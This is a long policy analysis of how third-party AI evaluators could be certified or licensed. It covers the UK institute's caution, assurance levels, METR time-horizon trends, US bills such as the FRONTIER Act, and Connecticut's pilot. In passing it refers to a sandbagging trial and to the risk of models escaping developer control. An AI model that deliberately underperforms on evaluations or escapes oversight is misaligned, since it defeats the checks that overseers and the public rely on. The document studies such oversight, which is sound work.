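Suppose Larkfield passes a proficiency test and finds most of the planted faults in a blind trial. Someone then has to decide what to write on Larkfield's certificate and what Larkfield may say about the models it tests. The UK institute has been cautious about such statements since its first months.

### Why the UK institute will not call a model safe

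The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, described safety testing as a young science with almost no established standards. It did not aim to designate any system "safe". It gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy, and took no responsibility for their release decisions. In October 2024, its staff extended the point to other evaluators with their "too nascent" remark.

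The AI Security Institute gives several reasons for this view. Its staff thought they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to bring out nearly everything a well-motivated attacker could get from a model. Nobody can safely test whether a model can cause a mass-casualty attack, so evaluators test something milder and must then show it is a good proxy. The institute had only begun to define which results would count as too dangerous. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how well hospitals defend their networks.

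Research could improve elicitation, proxies and thresholds, but part of the problem would remain even in a mature science. An evaluator can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do one dangerous thing, whereas a finding of safety has to cover everything any user might try. Saying that the science is "too nascent" therefore probably understates the case against a general certificate of safety.

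The argument still seems to hold after two years, although evaluators now have better tools and some shared guidance. The UK institute's scores for Mythos Preview were still rising at the largest computing budget it tested, and investigators in the sandbagging trial misclassified most of the models they examined. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, wrote in August 2025 that there were no prescribed standards for outside assessments, and that results were hard to compare without them. In October 2026 AISI was still setting out which technical practices developers most urgently needed.

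The Schwartz Reisman Institute (2024) at the University of Toronto was more optimistic. It judged that key features of an AI certification system, including trusted certification bodies, were already in place, although it was unsure whether the coming standards would be ready. The two positions are compatible because a certification body can be trustworthy before anyone knows how to measure safety, as long as it certifies something other than safety.

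### Three statements that sound alike

| Statement | What would have to be true | Does the argument defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| "This model is safe" | The model would not contribute to serious harm, whoever used it and however hard they tried | Yes |
| "This test was done properly" | The evaluator followed a sound written method and reported the result accurately | No, if there is a method to check against |
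| "This organisation is competent to do such tests" | The evaluator can do this kind of test well again and again | Only where nobody can tell good work from bad |

The meaning of "done properly" depends on who did the checking and what they checked. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of check. A replication shows that somebody else ran the test and got the same result. A methodology review shows that the design is sensible, but can't catch mistakes made while running the test. A holistic review examines the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, but it is based on documents, which may describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it actually works.

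A certificate should therefore say which check was done. If another firm reran Larkfield's hacking challenges and also counted 12 flags, Larkfield could truthfully say its result had been replicated. But the challenges might still measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a company.

An organisation can be competent in an immature science. It can keep good records, report its failures and turn down work it doesn't know how to do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) lists what usually makes an occupation a profession: training or certification, codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. An accreditor could check all of these today except standardised practices, which need a more mature science.

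But an evaluator's competence is specific to a kind of test. At an event described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the speaker Ahmad pointed out that no clear framework sets out which evaluators are trustworthy "and in what areas". Larkfield's skill with hacking challenges is no evidence that it could judge a model's answers about nerve agents, so its certificate should be limited to hacking.

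### Making a smaller claim

A certificate can make a claim about a model itself without conflicting with the UK institute's argument, as long as it claims less than "safe". For example, it could cover only one type of risk. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 that concerned only the risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR could examine that risk in some depth, although part of its confidence came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist. It also expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. But readers have to notice what such a narrow claim omits, because a model that is unlikely to escape human control might still help someone make a weapon.

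An evaluator can also state its confidence. Suppose a standard requires a true success rate below 20%, and a model solves 12 of Larkfield's 100 challenges. If the challenges are independent, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of 7.0% to 19.8%, so Larkfield can just barely certify that the model meets the standard. If the challenges are related in groups, as in the earlier example, the interval widens to roughly 5% to 27%, and Larkfield can't certify the model. In both cases, Larkfield can truthfully report that the model solved 12 challenges, as long as it also reports how hard it tried to get the model to solve them.

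### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a more systematic answer, which gives every audit of a developer one of four AI Assurance Levels. The level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, and rises with the auditor's time and access. The costs below are the paper's loose estimates, and the last column is its forecast from January 2026.

| Level | Time | Access | Cost | Feasible |
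|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an ordinary connection, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
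| 3. High | Several years | Everything about every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At the limited level, an auditor runs its own tests, probes the model's limits and interviews a few key staff. It should find abilities that appear under standard methods, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take skill to bring out, as well as anything the company hides, because it largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The description of the work is the most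 informative part of the certificate, because an auditor that had barely looked could also truthfully report finding no evidence.

A moderate-level auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the model it examined is the one customers get, and compares release decisions with the company's rules. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditor could then certify that it had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its own procedure for this release. It could still miss a secret training run, a sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas it did not sample.

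High assurance requires a lead auditor who stays for years, sees major decisions as the company makes them and can read internal messages about safety. Such an auditor could certify that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The certificate would depend on the monitoring equipment working as intended. Even then, a reader who suspected the company of exploiting every gap would not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

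An auditor at the highest level of assurance assumes the company is trying to cheat. Several unconnected teams check one another's conclusions, and specialists take apart samples of the computing hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying arms-control treaties, and suggest it might eventually support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. They consider this level infeasible today. For now, they recommend limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

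The levels are useful because they require an auditor to disclose how much it took on trust. They do less to address the UK institute's doubts about the tests themselves, because deeper access protects an auditor from a dishonest company but can't make up for a method that doesn't work. The investigators in the sandbagging trial did badly even though they could examine the models' internal workings, which is more access than limited assurance requires.

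The lists of what each level would detect are also expert judgments, not measured detection rates. Brundage and colleagues do want funders to pay for studies of whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If two auditors working at the moderate level often disagreed about the same company, the label "moderate assurance" would be too strong.

### How long a certificate stays true

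METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months. After *t* months it has therefore grown by this factor:

growth = 2^(*t*/3.6)

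| Time since an audit | Growth | A horizon of 8 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 25 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 81 hours |

In the six months between audits, the best models would go from doing a day's work to doing about three days' work. After a year, they would be able to do two working weeks' work.

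The growth rate of time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis under different assumptions and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

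An institute could use these figures to set an expiry date. Suppose it considers a horizon of 32 hours dangerous, and a company's best model has a measured horizon of 8 hours. The horizon would have to double twice to reach the limit, which would take about 7 months if the company's new models kept to the trend. If the true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, it would take less than 3 months. Audits every six months would be frequent enough in the first case but not in the second.

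This calculation applies to a certificate that covers a company's models in general, because most of the growth comes from new models. A single named version doesn't become more capable every 3.6 months. If Larkfield certifies one, the certificate should still expire, because users may find better prompts and tools for that version and the developer may change the product around it, but the table doesn't show when.

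A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't mean a tenfold increase in ability or danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models went from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is also based largely on software tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment, and when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. A certificate covering chemistry may therefore need a quite different expiry date from one covering software.

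Approved methods also become outdated, as METR's own test shows. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a human at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the error range fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. About five weeks later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were solving almost all its tasks. The newer Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Results had also become more sensitive to the choice of analysis. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

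METR kept comparing models with the time humans take, but added longer and more open-ended tasks. If an institute had approved the original 170 tasks as a fixed list, its approval would soon have been of little use for the newest models. An approval of the procedure for building and extending the list could have stayed useful for much longer. The institute would still have had to check the added tasks, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

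A saturated test can also remain valid for a narrower purpose. If a standard allows 20 flags and a new model captures 97, Larkfield's challenges have correctly shown that the model exceeds the limit. They can no longer show which of two very capable models is better at hacking, but the standard doesn't require that comparison.

An expiry date alone is a crude way to end a certificate. Brundage and colleagues prefer "live certification", in which the certificate names the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. An important change to any of these suspends or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. Auditors would examine slow-moving areas such as governance once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically in between. There is no consensus yet on which changes are important,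 and if every small update suspended the certificate, it would rarely be in force.

### What readers will take it to mean

A buyer deciding whether to use the model may read "tested by an approved evaluator" as "passed". If a court had to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, Larkfield's certificate would be some evidence that the developer hired a competent tester for one type of risk, but not that it acted on the result. The difference between hiring a tester and acting on its findings would matter more if a law attached benefits to approval. Most other people would see only a logo or a headline.

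The evidence about such misreadings is indirect. Newsroom America cites MIT Technology Review as saying that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures were complex. A badge on a website would lack the long explanation that came with that chart.

An accurate but narrow audit can also mislead. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than people. The labels of Brundage and colleagues carry a similar risk. A "high assurance" audit could conclude, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor, but an advertisement that mentioned only the assurance level would sound like praise.

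Adding warnings also has a drawback. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2023), part of the UK government, pointed out that some sustainability labels had little impact because consumers did not recognise them. It recommended involving consumers and affected people in designing certification schemes. An institute could do this cheaply by showing draft certificates to buyers, lawyers and members of the public and asking what they think has been promised.

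Some organisations already publish the limits of their findings. HITRUST, which certifies the security of AI systems, tells readers that its certificate is not exhaustive and does not replace ISO/IEC 42001. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a stronger example. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that they can't check the conclusion.

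For Larkfield, a truthful public statement might read:

> Larkfield ran 100 hacking challenges on version 3.2 of this model in January 2027, with safeguards off and a limit of 10 million tokens per challenge. The model solved 12. Its score was still rising at the limit, so it could probably solve more with a higher limit. This statement is not a finding that the model is safe. Larkfield did not test other risks or examine the developer's security. The developer paid for the work and removed nothing from this statement, which expires on 31 July 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its tools.

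The institute's approval of Larkfield belongs in a separate document, with its own scope and expiry date. If Larkfield mentions that approval in a report, it should add that the institute has examined the firm's ability to run hacking tests but has not reviewed the report or the model.

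## How would licensing by the US institute work?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft proposed in June 2026 by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Under section 112, the director of the US institute would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the largest developers would be legally required to hire a licensed one.

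Congress has not passed the draft, and its sponsors have since introduced a narrower bill that puts a different official in charge of licensing. But the later bill keeps the draft's main test for granting a licence almost word for word, so any weakness in that test still matters.

### What an applicant would have to show

If Larkfield wanted a licence, it would first send the director a plan covering:

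- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge how well a developer controls catastrophic risks
- the methods it would use to check that the developer obeys the act's rules on transparency and audits
- its procedure for prescribing fixes and checking that the developer makes them
- its way of keeping these methods up to date as models and companies change

Larkfield would also have to report its funding sources and audit its staff and leaders for ties to AI companies. The director could consult panels of experts on particular risks before granting or revoking a licence.

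The director would then have to make two findings. One is that Larkfield has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The other is that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it audits achieve acceptable protection against each category of catastrophic risk. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in one of these ways:

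- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Larkfield would fail at this step because it tests only hacking. Even its hacking tests fit the definition badly, because they measure how much a model helps an unskilled attacker, whereas the draft counts a cyberattack only if the model acts largely on its own. To qualify, the firm would have to hire chemists, biologists and specialists in loss of control, or join a bigger firm.

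The draft would also have the institute catalogue existing evaluation methods and test how well they work, which is method validation. But section 112 does not make a licence depend on the results, so the director could license a firm whose benchmarks the institute had never tested.

### What a licensed evaluator would do

A developer would have to hire an IVO if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It would have to arrange its first audit within a year of the act becoming law, and audits would then follow every six months.

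The IVO could demand unredacted documents, interviews with staff, access to systems and anything else it reasonably needed. That would be far more access than METR had in its ten days with Mythos 5.1. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules to protect its trade secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report.

That report would go to the director and set out the audit's scope, methods and limitations, the weaknesses the IVO found and the fixes it recommended. A senior person at the IVO would sign it and certify that the firm was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer would send the director its own report, with the IVO's signed opinion on whether the developer's response was good enough. If a new ability or a change to a model later undermined one of the IVO's findings, the IVO would have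 seven days to report this. This rule resembles the "live certification" that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The director could also order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is probably the draft's best check on the evaluators. If a second IVO did the extra audit, the institute could compare the two reports, and over several years it might learn which IVOs tend to miss problems. Clients and outside scientists would learn much less, because audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests and the institute would publish only summaries of findings across many audits.

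A developer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO or refusing it access, but Section 112 sets no such fine for failing to act on the IVO's recommendations.

Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had audited, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, many firms might stay out of the market, since one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be the main one.

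### How an evaluator could lose its licence

The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that its plan was materially misleading, or that the IVO had seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or broken its other obligations. Two further grounds for revocation concern whether the IVO's methods work.

One ground for revoking a licence is that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. Some rule like this is necessary, because other tests may age as quickly as METR's time-horizon test did. But METR kept adding harder tasks, and it would be odd to punish a firm for doing that. The sensible reading is that an IVO loses its licence if it keeps using an obsolete test, not whenever one of its tests becomes obsolete. The draft partly supports this reading, since an applicant's plan must explain how its methods will keep up, and the director could suspend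 or discipline an IVO instead of revoking its licence.

The other ground for revoking an IVO's licence is that models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable protection. This holds IVOs to account for results, but it could also punish them for a developer's failure. Suppose an IVO finds a serious weakness and recommends a fix, but the developer ignores it. The model then lacks acceptable protection, and on one reading the IVO must lose its licence. A cautious IVO might therefore avoid the developers that most need an audit.

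### Could the director truthfully make the finding?

The draft defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The natural way to write this is:

*B* > *p* × *L*

Here *B* is the model's expected benefit, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe after the developer has applied its safeguards, and *L* is the loss the catastrophe would cause. The highest acceptable probability is therefore *B*/*L*.

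Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the director expects the model to bring $50 billion of benefits, the standard allows a probability of catastrophe of up to 1%. If the director expects $500 billion, because the model might speed up medical research, the standard allows up to 10%. The standard therefore allows more danger from a model that is expected to be more useful, and two officials with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions if they expect different benefits.

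The director would have to make this judgment about a plan, before the IVO had audited anything and perhaps before the developer had built the models in question. The checks described in earlier sections would supply only part of the evidence:

| What the director would need to know | What existing checks can show |
|---|---|
| How likely a model with a given test score is to cause a catastrophe | Very little. A study of novices can link the score to success at a safer substitute task |
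| How often the IVO misses a dangerous model | A rough rate for planted faults, which may not resemble real ones |
| Whether the developer will fix what the IVO finds | Nothing |
| How large the model's benefits will be | Nothing |

Even the second row is expensive to fill in, because a precise rate takes dozens of planted faults.

If "ensure" has its ordinary meaning, then, no known check of an evaluator's methods could support the finding. A strict director would license nobody, and developers would have to hire a licensed IVO when none existed. A more relaxed director would grant licences on expert judgment, and a court might well accept that if the director explained the decision reasonably. "Adequate" leaves some room for judgment, and an expert panel could reject a plan that left out an obvious test. But the director would then be telling the public that an evaluator's plan ensures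 acceptable protection, when the evidence showed only that the plan was one of the better ones available.

Congress could require a finding that the director is able to make. For example, the law could require published evidence of each test's error, a good result in a blind trial for each risk the applicant wants to assess, and a list of what its methods would miss. This finding would provide less information about the models, but an applicant could prove it and a rival could challenge it.

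The timetable adds to the difficulty. The draft allows 60 days to establish the institute by law and another three months to appoint its director, which would leave about seven months to write the rules, judge the applications and have IVOs ready for work. Section 112 would expire three years after the act became law, leaving time for only four or five rounds of audits. That is a short record for judging a firm that may encounter a serious fault once in several years.

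### Which models the draft would miss

Section 112 covers a developer's "frontier models", which the draft defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. Some of these advanced the frontier. Anthropic would probably still have to hire an IVO, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the act's duties concern frontier models, so the IVO's mandatory assessment could leave out most of the models Anthropic released that year.

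The gap will probably grow. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same ability by 80% each year, matching a model that now needs 10^26 operations would take 2 × 10^25 after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. Under the June draft, the director could only recommend a new definition to Congress, with the first recommendations due by January 2028.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell which models the law covered. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so a regulator relying on those estimates might think it was supervising a model that was legally exempt. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by selecting models by their measured hacking ability, but someone then has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

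### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's provisions on frontier AI as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the "adequate to ensure" finding and the comparison of benefits with catastrophic risks, but changes many of the provisions around them.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants licences | The director of the US institute | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
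| Who must hire a licensed IVO | Developers with over $500 million of revenue in a year | Developers with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years |
| When the duty starts | One year after the act becomes law | One year after the first IVO with room for a client gets a licence, at the earliest |
| What the public sees | Summaries of findings across many audits | A redacted copy of each IVO report |
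| If a developer ignores the IVO's advice | The IVO may lose its licence | The IVO can keep its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix |

Several of these changes fix problems in the draft. Developers would no longer have to hire an IVO before any existed, and evaluators would have less reason to avoid difficult clients. The July text also adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of catastrophic risks, so the law would cover Larkfield's work on unskilled attackers.

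Larkfield could also enter the market as a subcontractor. An IVO could give part of an assessment to a specialist, as long as the IVO remained responsible for the whole assessment. The specialist would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Larkfield could therefore do the hacking tests for a larger firm without learning to assess biological weapons risks. But the government would approve the larger firm's plan, so the quality of Larkfield's tests would depend heavily on how well that firm chose its subcontractors.

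The bill also creates a second kind of evaluator, which needs no licence. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and over $50 million of revenue in three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer would judge the auditor's competence when choosing whom to hire, much as developers do now, and no official would check it in advance.

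Licensed IVOs would have more influence than under the June draft. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop developing, releasing or using the model. A method that raised as many false alarms as the investigators did in the sandbagging trial could therefore lead the Secretary to stop a harmless product. The bill gives some protection by requiring the Secretary to explain a final order in writing and, if the department has published relevant methods, to apply them first.

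The July text does not solve the coverage problem. It requires the Under Secretary to review the computing threshold every two years and take account of more efficient algorithms, but it allows only increases, even though such algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold.

Moving the licensing away from the institute also has a drawback. The institute has tested dozens of models, while the Under Secretary would start with an unstaffed office and have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up that office. The Under Secretary could ask the institute for help. An annual report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would at least show how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

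### What Congress had before it in December

The July bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

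By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were two other proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

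Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (news release, Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he had already praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside every AI company. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would send government evaluators into the companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

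| Proposal | Who examines models or developers | What the government approves | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed private IVOs | The IVO | Independence, and a plan "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private IVOs for the largest developers; unlicensed auditors for compliance | The IVO | The same, with a check of staff qualifications |
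| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The model | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Whether risky work may continue | Danger, including how fast capabilities grow |

The last two proposals rely mainly on the government's own judgment of models, which makes licensing private evaluators less important. But a regulator that had to decide on every major release would probably still want help from private evaluators, and would then need some way to choose which ones to trust. The UK institute's objection to calling any model safe would also apply more directly to this regulator than to a licensing office, since the public could easily take the regulator's approval to mean that a model is safe.

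Other bills would give the institute a firmer legal basis. A substitute text for H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish it within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct it to track how far AI systems can do the research needed to develop their own successors. A law like this would make it harder for a future Commerce Secretary to close the institute, and might help it keep staff. But it would not let the institute license anyone unless it included a provision like section 112.

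### The arguments over licensing

Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public standard and lets competing evaluators find the best way to meet it. Congress would not have to write a test method into law and amend it whenever the science changed. The government could revoke an evaluator's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice.

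The first part of this argument is strong because tests quickly become outdated. The second part works less well for catastrophes because they are rare. Someone can check a water laboratory's results every week, but a bad IVO could approve dangerous models for years before anything went wrong. Competition might then reward the evaluator that developers found easiest to deal with. The government would need blind trials and repeat audits to find bad evaluators sooner. Both texts allow repeat audits, but neither requires a blind trial.

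Much of the opposition to the June draft concerned a provision unrelated to evaluators, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that it offered too little to justify restricting states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written for the same reason. The July bill narrowed the restriction. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill for that change and for its auditing provisions in a statement on Capitol Releases.

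A more basic objection is that licensing may be the wrong tool for so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a policy blueprint with the same name, points out that the blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors. It argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent, but warns that a government requirement would be effective only if the US institute had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. This seems a fair challenge to section 112. Licensing several firms to audit five companies, and then auditing those firms, could take more government expertise than auditing the companies directly. Private IVOs make more sense if they can pay for specialists whom the government can't recruit, or if the number of developers grows.

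Developers have made their own proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023. That would license the product, which is closer to the MONITOR Act than to section 112. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

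David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies ask for rules they can easily afford so that smaller rivals can't compete. It has some force against a rule that every developer must hire an expensive evaluator, but is weaker against the July text, which requires a licensed IVO only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Start-ups below that threshold wouldn't have to pay for one.

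Capture could still happen in the licensing process. The few companies that hired IVOs would be the IVOs' main source of income, and those companies' staff would know more than most officials about which tests were practical. If the Under Secretary relied on their advice to decide what counted as an adequate plan, the largest developers could shape the tests they had to pass, even though the law placed no burden on their smaller rivals.

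## Who else accredits AI evaluators, or proposes to?

Two US states, Singapore, the European Union and a cybersecurity body have begun to set out who counts as a qualified AI evaluator, though Congress has not passed a licensing law. Most of these schemes are new or not yet open. At least three cover evaluators' test methods as well as their staff's skills. None has published a requirement that evaluators correctly assess a model whose abilities or faults are already known.

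### Connecticut

From 1 October 2027, Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will be able to approve up to five IVOs in a pilot programme. The pilot was originally in a section of Senate Bill 5, but the legislature replaced that section with "substantially similar provisions" in House Bill 5222 (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). House Bill 5222 became law on 19 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy* (2026).

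Under the enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), an applicant names the harms it wants to check for. For each risk it must supply:

- its own definition of an acceptable level of risk
- measurable metrics
- target levels for those metrics, with the data behind them
- a procedure for checking that verified models keep meeting the targets

The applicant also describes its audit methods, its staff's qualifications and its policies on conflicts of interest.

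Larkfield, which tests only hacking, could apply in Connecticut without hiring chemists, because the state lets applicants choose their own scope. The federal draft of June 2026 would have rejected it for that narrow scope. Larkfield might offer to verify that a model gives little help to unskilled attackers, and set the target at no more than 20 flags out of 100.

The department would therefore see the method, at least on paper. But Larkfield would have written the test and set the pass mark, and an official would have to judge whether 20 flags means "little help". The act does not specifically ask for a trial with novices, which would be the best evidence. But the commissioner can demand any additional information, and could probably use that power to require a blind trial without a new law.

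It is unclear whether the department has anyone who could judge the result. The same act also covers baby food, mould removal and juice bars, and the department must run the AI pilot "within available appropriations", which means without new money.

Developers don't have to use an IVO, and the main reason to use one is a possible advantage in court. Suppose a novice uses a verified model to destroy a shop's computers, and the shop sues the developer. The developer could show the court Larkfield's verification, because hacking is within the scope that the state approved. If the model had instead injured someone with bad medical advice, the verification would be inadmissible. The act leaves the court to decide how much weight the evidence carries in a private lawsuit.

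The developer could not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It would also lose the benefit if it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The pilot is supposed to cover privacy harms too, but verification counts as evidence only in claims for personal injury or property damage, so a developer has less reason to pay for a privacy check.

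The commissioner can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was checking for and that harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This rule is fairer than the June federal draft, under which an IVO might have lost its licence because a developer ignored its advice, but it still applies only after harm has occurred.

The pilot runs until 31 March 2031, but the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut. In those 15 months the department has to approve the IVOs, which then have to find clients and verify some models. The evaluation will probably show more about whether developers wanted to take part than about whether verification prevented harm.

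### California

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report on how they assess and address catastrophic risk, but it does not provide for approving evaluators. Developers must disclose in the report whether an independent third party reviewed those efforts, according to CalMatters (2025), but the law does not require such a review. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes amendments that would have required third-party assessments.

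*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, defends California's law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Under the law, developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But Singer and colleagues also conclude that California will need a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem, because checking claims requires skilled people.

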